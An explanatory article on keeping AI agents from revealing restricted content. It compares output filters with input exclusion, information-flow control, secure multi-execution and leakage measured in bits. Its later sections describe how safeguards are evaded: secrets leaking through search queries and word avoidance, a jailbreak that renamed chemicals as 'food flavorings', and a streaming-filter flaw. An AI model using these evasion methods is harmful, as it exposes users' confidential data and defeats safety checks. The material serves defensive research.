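# Keeping AI agents from computing restricted content, compared with filtering their output

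## How an agent handles restricted content, and where a restriction can be placed

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. On each pass, the model can call a tool, such as a document search or a calendar. The program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and the loop ends when the model writes an answer. Agents often work with restricted content, meaning information that a given recipient must not learn. Builders can keep an agent from revealing this content in two broad ways. An output filter checks text that the model has already written, and passes, blocks or edits it. A generation-path constraint applies before or while the model writes the text, and restricts the model's inputs, steps, choice of words or weights (the numbers learned in training).

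Checking a chatbot's answer made sense because almost nothing else left the system. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) argue that agents lack this single checkpoint. An agent reads many data stores at once and passes their contents through queries and tool calls well before it answers. It also keeps memory between sessions and often has wider permissions than the task needs.

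Restricted content can be a secret that someone supplies at run time, such as a patient record, a password, or an unannounced decision. It sits in a file or a message and arrives at a definite moment, so a program can withhold it or tag it. Whether it counts as restricted depends on who is asking. The second kind of restricted content is dangerous knowledge that the model picked up in training, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful. This knowledge is spread through the weights and present in every run of the model, so there is no separate file to lock.

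A run-time secret is the easier example. An employee asks a company assistant to book a team meeting. The company has eight offices, and a confidential memo records the decision to close the one in Leeds. The employee is not allowed to read the memo, but the assistant can search it because its account has wider access.

### One run, from prompt to log

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most agents follow roughly the same order. The program first assembles a prompt, which in Codex lists general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on the working environment, and then the user's request. A company assistant usually adds a search at this point. Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, looks up company data before it calls the model, a step Microsoft calls "grounding". According to Microsoft,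 the lookup is limited to data that the user can already open. A search under that rule would never return the Leeds memo to this employee.

The next step is the forward pass, which turns the prompt into a prediction of the next word. The program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model converts them layer by layer into lists of numbers called hidden states. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the last layer has one hidden state per token position, and each depends only on the tokens up to that position.

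The memo can in principle be recovered from these numbers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard models of this type, two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states. They also built an algorithm that recovers the prompt by trying each token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the observed state, fixing that token, and moving on to the second position. The proof may not cover models whose numbers are rounded to save memory, and the algorithm needs the states at every position of a layer. An ordinary user never has those states, but someone holding a leaked cache might.

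The model uses its last hidden state to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. Constrained decoding restricts this choice by removing some tokens from the candidates before the program picks.

Many models use this process to write a reasoning trace, in which they work through the problem before answering or acting. Bolin explains that Codex receives the trace on the user's machine as a readable summary and an encrypted block, and sends both with its next request. Later steps can therefore still draw on whatever the memo contributed to the reasoning.

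To use a tool, the model writes a request that names the tool and its arguments. The model cannot run anything itself, so a natural place for a rule is between the request and its execution. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) presents FlowSeal, which intercepts requests at this point. When the agent reads data, FlowSeal allows the call and records which protected records were returned. When the agent tries to send or share something, FlowSeal checks the destination, permitting trusted ones and refusing untrusted ones. For destinations in between, a separate model compares the message with the protected records. FlowSeal therefore combines the two designs. The destination rule constrains the agent's steps, while the comparison is an output filter applied to the tool call instead of the answer.

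The program then appends the tool's result to the prompt and calls the model again. In the example, the assistant searches for office information, and the results include the memo. In the loop that Bolin describes, each new prompt contains all of the previous one, so every prompt from then on includes the memo.

An output filter usually runs when the model stops calling tools and writes its answer. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, output checks run only for the agent that produces the final output, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*. When one agent hands work to another, a builder who wants to check the tool calls in between has to attach a separate check to each tool. Many applications also display tokens as the model produces them, so a filter that needs the complete answer must either delay the display or act after the reader has seen part of the text.

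The run also leaves copies of restricted content that blocking the answer does not remove. Providers keep the computation from earlier prompts and reuse it when a new prompt opens with exactly the same text, which saves a lot of work in a loop that resends everything. Logs store the content more directly. The documentation page *Tracing* says that OpenAI's toolkit records model outputs and tool calls by default. Microsoft logs interactions with Copilot Chat for auditing and legal discovery.

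| Stage | Generation-path constraint that could act there | Check on text that already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Training, before any run | Remove dangerous material from the training data, or alter the weights afterwards | None |
| Context assembly | Leave the document out, or attach a label naming who may read it | None from the model yet |
| Forward pass | Alter the hidden states | None, since there is no text |
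| Token choice | Remove tokens from the candidates | Filter that reads the partial text |
| Reasoning trace | The same limits on tokens | Filter or summary before display |
| Tool call | Allow or refuse by tool, destination and label | Scan of the arguments |
| Tool result | Keep it out of the prompt and show the model only a placeholder | Scan of the result |
| Answer | Fixed format with few possible values | Output filter in its usual place |
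| Caches and logs | Separate caches by user; don't record certain fields | Redaction before storage |

### What an observer can see

A channel is any place where someone can observe an effect of the run. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for systems of several cooperating agents, lists seven: the final answer, messages between agents, tool call arguments, tool call results, shared memory, logs, and files the system produces. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) uses the same seven and groups visible reasoning with the logs. Caches, response times and network traffic are missing from both lists but are also channels, since an outsider can sometimes measure them.

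Different people watch different channels. The employee sees the answer and perhaps the reasoning. A search company sees the queries that reach it, and an engineer sees logs. With the Leeds memo in its prompt, the assistant could give the closure away to any of them:

- In the answer, the assistant writes that it left out Leeds because the office is about to close.
- In the reasoning trace, the model works through the closure while comparing rooms, and the employee opens the panel that displays this text.
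- In a search query, the assistant asks a public search engine for rooms to hire in Leeds "after office closure", and the search company now has the news.
- In a log, the software stores the memo in full as a tool result, where an engineer repairing the calendar tool reads it.
- In a cache, the provider has kept its work on a prompt containing the memo, so someone who shares that cache and guesses the text as far as the word "Leeds" could get a quicker reply than with any other city.
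- By avoidance, the assistant offers rooms in seven offices and never in Leeds, with no explanation, although half the team works there.

Search queries can leak private information even when they are less careless than the one above. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 research tasks for *MosaicLeaks*, most of which make an agent alternate between private company documents and the web. They then gave a second model only the agent's web queries and asked it to infer private facts. In their illustration, an agent searches twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a company called Lee's Market, then includes the figure 15% in a query on a new subject. Each query looks harmless alone, but together they reveal that the company's traffic grew by 15%. Agents from several model families leaked information this way, too often for a company to treat it as a rare accident.

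*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) provides direct evidence of something close to avoidance. Models received a secret word and an instruction not to reveal it, then wrote a short story. A second model then saw two stories and had to pick the one written with a given secret, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. It scored up to 79%, even though the secret word never appeared in any story. When told to avoid every theme connected with the word, most models overcorrected, and the guesser's accuracy on their stories fell well below 50%. One model that was hiding "patience" wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at over ninety. Accuracy that far below 50% is still informative, because an observer who knows the pattern can reverse the guess.

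A filter looking for the secret word would have passed every one of those stories. How far this applies to a booking assistant is less clear. In the same experiments, short jokes leaked nothing and structured essays leaked little for most models, so a two-line confirmation gives the memo few chances to affect its wording. But the assistant's choice of office can depend on the memo however short the message is.

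### Three meanings of "not computed"

When someone claims that an agent "never computed" a piece of restricted content, the claim can describe three quite different situations.

The content may never have been available to the agent. If the search leaves the memo out, the model's prompt is the same as if the memo did not exist, and nothing later in the run can reveal the closure through any channel. This is the strongest of the three, but it holds only as long as the exclusion works. Such an exclusion failed in early 2026, when Microsoft's Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential despite company policies meant to prevent it (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*). According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that caused the assistant to pick up labelled items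 from the sent and draft folders.

A program can also let a model process restricted content but confine the result. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called FIDES that can store a tool result in a variable and show the main model only the variable's name. If the task requires reading the contents, a quarantined model reads them. This model has no tools, and constrained decoding limits its reply to a fixed form, such as yes or no. The memo still goes through a forward pass, and hidden states that encode it exist for a while, but the design controls where the content can go next. Telling a model not to reveal the content is much weaker, as the secret-word stories show, and hardly counts as confinement.

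The last possibility is that the model wrote the content out and a filter then blocked it. "Not computed" is false in this case, but the employee can't tell that from the polite refusal. The sentence about Leeds may still exist in a trace or a log.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, offer a notation that separates these cases. They write a run as a chain:

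S → z → x → y → o

Here S is the sensitive source, z the part the system selects, x the prompt built from that part, y the result of running the agent, and o whatever an observer sees. Internal exposure is the set of sensitive items in z. External leakage is the set that someone can recover from o. If the search leaves out the memo, the memo never reaches z. With confinement, the memo reaches z and x, but the design is meant to keep it out of every o. When a filter blocks an answer, the closure has already reached y, and the filter removes it from one o.

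If the employee sees only the final message, a booking confirmation that contains nothing about Leeds, all three situations look identical. An observer who can also read a log, a query or a message between agents can tell them apart. When El Yagoubi and colleagues audited healthcare workflows, they found a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent. A check on the final answer would have missed this. The researchers distinguish such a leak from actual harm, which they say requires an unauthorised party to access the data. A draft in a log that nobody opens may do no damage, but anyone who opens the log later can read the secret.

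Keeping the memo away from the model is the obvious choice for many tasks. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data contain. Booking a room for next Tuesday is data independent with respect to the memo, so excluding the memo does no harm, but booking one for a date after the closure is not. Wherever the filter is placed, an assistant without the memo may reserve a room in a closed building, and one that avoids Leeds because of the memo has let it shape an action that the employee can see.

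### When the knowledge is in the weights

Making dangerous knowledge unavailable to a model means acting before or during training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on material related to biological threats. Before training, a list of blocked terms flagged suspect documents, a small classifier reviewed them, and the pipeline removed those judged harmful. The classifier used under 1% of the computation that training took. Filtering this early matters because a capability is extremely hard to remove once it is in a base model, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) stresses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is fairly positive about such filtering but lists errors and high costs among the problems. It adds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

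Training a model to refuse is closer to confinement, though restricted content can still leak out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, includes the argument that safety training often suppresses a model's abilities without removing them. An output filter handles this kind of content much as it handles the memo, but with no source document to compare the text with.

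The two kinds are also harder to separate in an agent. According to the same review, a model that never learned a dangerous procedure may still find it through online retrieval. The procedure then enters the prompt as a tool result, like the Leeds memo, even though it isn't in the weights.

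## What it means for information not to leak

The problem of the booking assistant and the Leeds memo is older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to someone else's program, called the service, and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the service's owner. The customer's data, like the memo, is a secret supplied at run time.

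Lampson listed ways the data could still get out. The service can write it to a file that the owner reads later, or send the owner a message. It can hide a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to see. It can also vary its load on the computer, so that another program can decode the data by measuring the slowdown. Lampson called files and similar stores storage channels, the bill a legitimate channel, and the slowdown a covert channel, which is one that nobody meant for communication. An agent's logs, answers and response times fall into the same three categories.

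One of Lampson's rules would stop all of these leaks by forbidding the confined program to keep memory between calls or to call another program. Lampson thought this "quite impractical", and an agent that obeyed it could not use tools. A less demanding alternative was to allow covert channels but limit how much information they can carry. To choose between the two, a builder needs an exact definition of "no leak" and a way to measure the leaks that remain.

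### Labels and joins

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives a label to every piece of data and every place that can hold data. A flow relation, written A → B, means that information labelled A may move to a place labelled B. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can move information in a way this relation does not allow.

The relation has to be transitive, meaning that A → B and B → C imply A → C. Otherwise a program could copy a secret to b and then b to c, with each step permitted, and end up making a copy that the rules forbid. Denning showed that with this and a few other mild assumptions, the labels form a lattice, so any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that both may flow to. Anything computed from two pieces of data gets the join of their labels.

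The simplest useful lattice has two labels, L for public and H for secret. Public data may flow to secret places, but not the reverse. The join of L and L is L, and every other combination gives H.

A company usually needs finer distinctions, so a label can instead list the people who may read the data. Data may then move only to places with the same readers or fewer, and the join keeps the people who appear on both lists:

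{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

If A, B and C may read one source, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. Similarly, if every employee may read the office calendar but only three directors may read a memo, only those directors may read anything built from the two. Denning's own example uses labels that list kinds of content, such as medical and financial, instead of permitted readers. Combining two records merges their lists, and a reader needs clearance for everything on the merged list.

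The join doesn't depend on what the computation does, so a count of the words in the memo gets the same label as a full copy. This makes the rule easy for a program to apply, but it also restricts a lot of harmless text.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Denning also separated two ways for information to move through a program. In an explicit flow, the program copies or transforms restricted data into an output:

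```
summary = memo.text
send(employee, summary)
```

In an implicit flow, the data only decides which instruction runs:

```
room = "Leeds"
if memo.closing_office == "Leeds": room = "York"
```

Nothing from the memo ends up in `room`, since both city names were in the program from the start. Yet an employee who knows how the program works and gets a room in York can conclude that Leeds is closing.

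Information flows even when the program skips the conditional instruction. An employee who gets a room in Leeds learns that Leeds is staying open. A tracker that attached the memo's label only to values assigned inside the branch would mark "York" as secret but let "Leeds" through as public. Denning therefore required that the condition's label be allowed to flow to every variable that any branch could change, whether or not that branch runs.

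Denning describes a machine designed by Fenton that enforces this while a program runs. It keeps a label for the program's current position. When the program enters a branch that depends on the memo, the machine joins the memo's label to the position's label, then blocks any assignment to a variable that isn't allowed to receive data with that label. A language model has no visible if-statements, so the software around it can't list the branches the model might have taken. Some agent designs enforce a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which rules out only explicit flows.

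### Noninterference

Noninterference defines security only by what people can see from outside a program, whereas flows describe how a leak happens inside it. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives the original definition, in which one group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands would not change anything the second group sees. In the paper's example, commands that create, edit or delete a secret file may not interfere with a certain user. If the file did not exist at first, the system must always tell that user that it does not exist. Noninterference therefore hides the file's existence as well as its contents.

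Algehed and Flanagan (2020), in *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (IFC is short for information-flow control), use a form that fits programs with labelled inputs and outputs. Two inputs x and y are equivalent for an observer with label ℓ, written x ∼ℓ y, if they look identical once someone deletes everything that the observer may not read. A program p is noninterfering if, for every label ℓ and every such pair of inputs:

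x ∼ℓ y implies p(x) ∼ℓ p(y)

In other words, if two inputs differ only in restricted data, the observer must see the same outputs.

Suppose an assistant has the memo in its prompt, and a filter deletes any mention of a closure from its output. Two runs have the same request, calendar and company data, but the memo names Leeds in one and Bristol in the other.

| What someone sees | Memo names Leeds | Memo names Bristol | Same? |
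|---|---|---|---|
| Employee: wording of the confirmation | "Your meeting is booked for Tuesday at 10." | "Your meeting is booked for Tuesday at 10." | Yes |
| Employee: offices on offer | Seven, without Leeds | Seven, without Bristol | No |
| Search company: query | "meeting rooms to hire Leeds" | "meeting rooms to hire Bristol" | No |
| Engineer: tool result in the log | Memo naming Leeds | Memo naming Bristol | No |

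The filter worked as intended in both runs, but the assistant still fails the test for the employee, the search company, and any engineer who is not allowed to read the memo. One differing row is enough to fail. If the search leaves the memo out, every row matches.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even with the same memo. The definition therefore has to require that anything the observer might see is equally likely under both memos. An example in *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) shows why comparing lists of possible outputs is not enough. A system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The list of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is, but if the system picks each of the three options a third of the time, its output matches the secret in two runs out of three, and someone who watches enough runs can work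 out the secret. Likewise, an assistant leaks if it offers Leeds in 20% of runs under one memo and 2% under the other, even though no single run looks odd.

The guarantee covers only what the analyst counts as visible. Algehed and Flanagan's basic definition compares two runs only if both finish, so a program that hangs whenever the memo names Leeds would pass. Goguen and Meseguer also exclude deductions from information the observer is allowed to have. If a public notice shows that the Leeds building is for sale, an employee may guess the closure without the assistant's help.

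This definition does not fit dangerous knowledge in a model's weights well. An analyst can swap the memo and run the same program again because the memo is an input, but a procedure the model learned in training is part of the program. The nearest equivalent is to compare a model trained with the material to one trained without it, and the two will probably differ in other ways too.

### Why a monitor that sees one run cannot enforce it exactly

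In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program run and stop it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has to judge each run on its own, using the steps so far, and reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. The rules it can enforce are all safety properties, which require that a specified bad thing never happens in any run.

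"Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file and, once it has, block every attempt to send a message. Schneider adds that replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one does not materially change the result. An output filter that edits a single answer therefore has the same limitation as one that blocks it.

Noninterference is not a safety property, because a single run can't show whether it was violated. Suppose the assistant books a room in York. Whether this reveals anything about the memo depends on what the assistant would have booked if the memo had been different. The monitor has access only to the actual run, which contains the York booking and a polite confirmation.

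Clarkson and Schneider built a general theory around this difference. They call the record of one run a trace. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented as a set of traces. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because it requires that, for each trace, the system also contain a trace with the secret inputs removed and the same public events. All the information-flow policies they investigated were hyperproperties, and none could be written as a trace property. Finkbeiner (2025) also describes information flow as requiring analysis of several runs together in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*.

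Checking a run against all the others takes a lot of computation. According to *Knowledge and Security* (Pucella, 2013), practical tools often approximate this by checking a safety property. A monitor can do so if it enforces a rule stricter than noninterference. Denning describes two early systems that gave each running program a fixed label p. The program could read from a only if a → p, and write to b only if p → b. It could therefore carry information from a to b only if that flow was permitted, whether the flow was explicit or implicit. Under this rule, an assistant with the employee's label couldn't open the memo, and one with the directors' label couldn't answer the employee.

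The drawback is that the monitor also refuses harmless actions. As Schneider points out, the extreme case is a policy that permits no runs at all. But a strict rule can reveal less than a filter that reads the text. If the system refuses all replies to the employee once the assistant has opened the memo, and the assistant opens it whatever it contains, the employee learns nothing from the refusal about which office is closing. If a filter blocks only replies that mention Leeds, whether it refuses a reply depends on what the memo says, so the employee can learn something about the closure from a refusal.

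### Running the program once for each label

Noninterference can be enforced without a strict rule of this kind if the system runs the program more than once. In 2010 Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, proposed running one copy for each label. With two labels, it works like this:

1. The public copy receives the public inputs, with a dummy value in place of each secret. Only this copy may produce public output.
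2. The secret copy receives all the inputs. The system discards any public output that this copy tries to produce.

Devriese and Piessens illustrate the method with a script in a webmail page. The script reads the email that a user is writing and adds the text to the web address of an image on another site, so loading the image sends the email to that site's owner. The script also adds a digit that shows whether the email contains "abc", so it has an implicit flow as well as an explicit one. Under secure multi-execution, the secret copy can read the email but can't request the image. The public copy requests the image but has only an undefined value in place of the email, so the owner receives nothing private.

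For the booking assistant, the public copy would get a blank memo and answer the employee. The secret copy would read the real memo and write only to places that only the directors can read. The reply to the employee can't depend on the memo, because the copy that wrote it never had the memo. For the employee, the result is the same as leaving the memo out of the prompt, but the directors still get answers that take the closure into account. The method can also keep response times from revealing anything about the memo, as long as the public copy never waits for the secret one.

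Secure multi-execution doesn't raise false alarms. If a program was already noninterfering, including in whether it finishes, its finished runs produce the same results as before. If the program was interfering, the system changes the program's behaviour without warning. For example, the assistant may start offering rooms in Leeds again.

Devriese and Piessens proved these results for a small deterministic language. With a language model, two copies that sample their words separately might disagree even about public matters, such as the time of the meeting. A builder could reduce such disagreements by giving both copies the same random choices, or by passing the public copy's results to the secret one. Devriese and Piessens do something similar when a program asks the user to confirm an action. The secret copy reuses the answer given to the public copy, so the user sees the question once.

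*Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (Algehed and Flanagan, 2021) explains that the number of runs depends on the lattice. With two labels, a program runs twice. If it combines data from Alice, Bob and Charlie, and the labels distinguish every combination of the three, it needs eight runs, and with n people it needs 2ⁿ. A coarser lattice gives any mixture of two people's data the most restrictive label, which reduces the number to n + 2. For ten people, that is 12 runs instead of 1,024. The extra runs are expensive for an agent because each one is a separate series of model calls.

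A cleverer mechanism can't avoid this overhead in general, according to Algehed and Flanagan (2020). A mechanism is secure if it makes every program noninterfering, and transparent if it doesn't change the behaviour of programs that are already secure. They proved that any mechanism with both properties is equivalent to a form of multi-execution, up to polynomial time. This means the multi-execution version takes at most polynomially longer on secure programs that were already reasonably fast.

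In the proof, the multi-execution version first applies the mechanism to a program to find which labels appear on the output. It then runs the original program once for each of these labels, giving it only the inputs that the label may see, and keeps only the output with that label. This version is also secure and transparent, so a fast mechanism of any design would give a fast way to do multi-execution. Algehed and Flanagan knew of no fast way to do it. They also proved that no efficient mechanism exists if it must treat the program as a black box and the labels can be arbitrary sets of people. They conjectured that access to the program's code would not help.

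These theorems cover programs that receive all their input at the start. An agent receives more input with each tool result, and Algehed and Flanagan saw no reason to think this case would be easier. The theorems' limit disappears if the builder gives up transparency. For example, a mechanism that deletes all output is secure and takes almost no computation. In practice, the question is how many harmless actions an agent's users will accept losing. Researchers have proved noninterference theorems for some agents, but with restrictions of this sort.

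### Measuring leaks in bits

Noninterference forbids any leak, however small, so an assistant that reveals only that one room is unavailable because of the memo fails the test, as does one that prints the whole memo. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* presents measuring how much information leaks as an attractive way to relax this standard and tolerate small leaks that are necessary in practice.

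The usual unit is the bit, which is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Let S be the secret and O everything that the observer sees in one run. H(S) is the observer's uncertainty about the secret beforehand, in bits, and H(S|O) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The leakage is the difference:

leakage = H(S) − H(S|O)

The leakage always equals H(O) − H(O|S), so it cannot be larger than H(O), the uncertainty about the observation. An observation with N distinct outcomes has at most log₂ N bits of uncertainty, so the observer learns at most log₂ N bits per run, however long the memo is and however the model processed it. A builder can apply this limit by counting the outcomes, without understanding the model.

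A quarantined model that can reply only "yes" or "no" has two outcomes, so its reply carries at most one bit. The count must include every outcome the observer can tell apart. If the model can also refuse, there are three outcomes and the limit rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the observer can also tell fast responses from slow ones, there are six outcomes and the limit is about 2.6 bits.

In the running example, one of eight offices is closing. If the employee thinks each is equally likely to close, the secret contains log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. The list of offices on offer in the table above has eight possible versions, each missing a different office, so it can reveal all 3 bits in a single run.

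A yes-or-no answer reveals less. The answer to "Is Leeds closing?" reveals about 0.54 bits on average, because seven times out of eight it is "no", which leaves seven candidates. The answer to a question that splits the offices into two groups of four reveals a full bit. Three questions that each halve the remaining candidates always identify the office, while asking about one office at a time may take seven.

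Limits on single answers add up, so over T runs an observer can learn at most T × log₂ N bits. According to *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025), an attacker who gains at most ℓ bits per query on average needs at least H(S)/ℓ queries to learn the whole secret. A random four-digit code holds about 13.3 bits, so finding it with certainty takes at least 14 yes-or-no answers. Consistent with this, *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found in experiments on seven language models that the number of queries an attack needed was roughly inversely proportional to the leakage per query. A builder who limits each answer to one bit still has to limit how many answers anyone can get about the same secret.

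Entropy, the H(S) above, can also mislead because it is an average. A password that is the factory default half the time and a random 128-bit key otherwise has about 65 bits of entropy, but an attacker who tries the default gets in half the time. The number of bits doesn't reflect how much a fact matters, either. If the company wants to hide whether it is closing any offices, the secret is at most one bit, and a single accurate yes or no reveals it completely.

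## Filters on the finished answer

An output filter does not limit how many bits of a secret can leak, but a builder can add one without first labeling the company's documents or retraining the model. A filter can also catch dangerous knowledge that comes from the model's weights, where there is no document to withhold.

### Patterns, classifiers and probes

The simplest filters look for patterns. Personal data often has a recognisable shape, such as the digits of a payment card or the @ in an email address, and the filter masks any text that matches. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) note in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a program can check a text against a list of banned phrasings in a single pass, without error. But a rule about phrasing can block harmless sentences and miss ones that reveal the secret. Suppose the company protects the Leeds memo by blocking any sentence that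 contains both "Leeds" and "close". The rule catches "the Leeds office will close in June", but it also blocks "the Leeds office is close to the station" and lets through "our lease on Wellington Street ends in June".

A classifier handles paraphrase better. It is usually a language model, often smaller than the one it guards, trained to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. The system blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also causes more false alarms.

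In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic generated training examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote questions and answers for each category. The researchers then created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. If a new threat appears, the builder edits the list and generates new data.

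The first version of Constitutional Classifiers checked the user's prompt and the model's output with separate classifiers, and attackers learned to exploit this separation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes prompts that told the model to use innocent names for sensitive chemicals, such as "food flavorings". The resulting answer looks harmless when a classifier checks it without the prompt. The replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the output together with the prompt.

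All of these output classifiers can run while the model is still generating the answer. A streaming filter scores each prefix, which is the text up to the current token, and stops the answer when a score is too high. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict at every token whether the complete answer would be harmful.

That training target creates a problem when two answers open with the same harmless paragraph but only one goes on to a dangerous procedure. Because the classifier has to predict whether the whole answer will be harmful, the best it can do on the shared paragraph is give an intermediate score. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training so that tokens the classifier confidently scores as harmful count most, and low scores on a harmless opening are barely penalized. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, instead marked where harm begins in each unsafe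 training response, labeling the tokens before that point safe and those from that point on unsafe.

The cheapest streaming filter is a linear probe, which reuses the hidden states that the guarded model computes anyway:

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of hidden-state values at the current token, W holds one learned weight for each value, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word cannot stop an answer. They estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token. The probe is still an output filter because it only decides whether the text goes out and does not change the model's computation.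 However, only someone with access to the model's internals can use one.

### What the reader has already seen

A filter that runs on the finished answer can withhold all of it, whereas a streaming filter leaves the reader with everything shown before it fired, including any harmful text.

Sharma and colleagues measured how often an output classifier stops an answer containing chemical-weapons knowledge too late. They took 10,000 complete outputs from jailbreak attempts, of which their system blocked 96.7%. Where only the output classifier had caught the attempt, they had a language model judge whether the text up to the token where it fired was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. The share must be higher among the answers that the output classifier cut off, because the input classifier stopped other attempts before an answer began.

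The software around the classifier can make this worse. During a public test of an earlier version, a deployment flaw let the software send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. As a result, one participant seemed to have broken the defence completely.

An early alarm can mean that a filter is judging the prompt rather than the response. Lenin and colleagues tested their filter on 332 pairs of responses. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. After the first phase of training, the filter handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, firing on just the harmful response. It fired on both responses in 45.8% of pairs, on neither in 40.4%, and never on the safe one alone. On the harmful responses, its median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harm began. The filter had mostly learned to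 judge the prompt, because nearly 98% of the unsafe responses in its training data were harmful from the first token.

A second phase of training on safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts taught the model to read the response. Lenin and colleagues then averaged the weights of the two models, which raised overall accuracy but lost some of the improvement in timing. In an earlier round of this work, the second model alone caught 72.6% of the harm that began mid-response, compared with 47.6% for the averaged model.

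For the most severe categories, they advise holding back a short buffer of text before display. This gives the filter a few more tokens in which to detect a problem, but makes the reader wait slightly longer. (Some decoding methods instead certify text before releasing it, but those constrain generation.) A buffer matters even more for a run-time secret. A dangerous procedure usually takes paragraphs, so a filter that fires at the second step still withholds most of it. But the memo's secret is one word, so if the filter needs the full phrase "Leeds is closing" to detect the leak, the employee will already have read the phrase unless the text is buffered.

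### Detection, false alarms and cost

The published measurements for these three systems cover harmful content that a model can produce from its training, so they do not show how well a filter would protect a memo.

| System | Design | Detection | False alarms | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, improved version | Input classifier and streaming output classifier | Blocked over 95% of new kinds of jailbreak attempt, against 14% with safety training alone | Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points | 23.7% on top of running the model |
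| Cunningham and colleagues, final version | Probe on every exchange, with a second classifier for suspicious ones | One serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts | Refused 0.05% of real traffic | 3.5% of the cost of the earlier two-classifier design |
| Lenin and colleagues, English version | Separate model with 0.8 billion parameters that scores every response token | Missed 19.5% of unsafe benchmark responses | Flagged 14.3% of safe benchmark responses | 0.37 milliseconds per token for each of 64 simultaneous answers on one H100 chip |

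The systems cannot be ranked from these rows because 14.3% and 0.05% come from very different tests. Real traffic is mostly ordinary conversation, whereas the benchmarks in the last row are full of borderline responses.

Before the improved system, Sharma and colleagues tested a much stricter prototype by offering prizes of up to $15,000 for breaking it. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to find one jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, too much for any company to deploy it. When tested on a sample of the same attacks, the improved system let through even fewer than the prototype, although nobody had designed those attacks to beat it. It also refused far less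 ordinary traffic, but its false alarms affected people with legitimate questions about chemistry more than other users.

Most of the reduction in successful attacks came from refusing questions rather than filtering answers. On a sample of prompts from the prize programme, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

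Cunningham and colleagues reduced their system's computation by having the probe screen all traffic and send only about 5.5% of it to a second classifier. The system then combines the two scores, so a false alarm from the probe adds some computation but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. The final system uses about a fortieth of the computation needed to run their exchange classifier on all traffic.

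The robustness result is less certain than the savings. The researchers define a "serious vulnerability" as an attack that got at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer on more than five of eight target questions. Testers found one in 198,000 attempts on the newer design. They would have found about four at the rate measured for the older design, so the difference could partly be luck. Expert testers outside the prize programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

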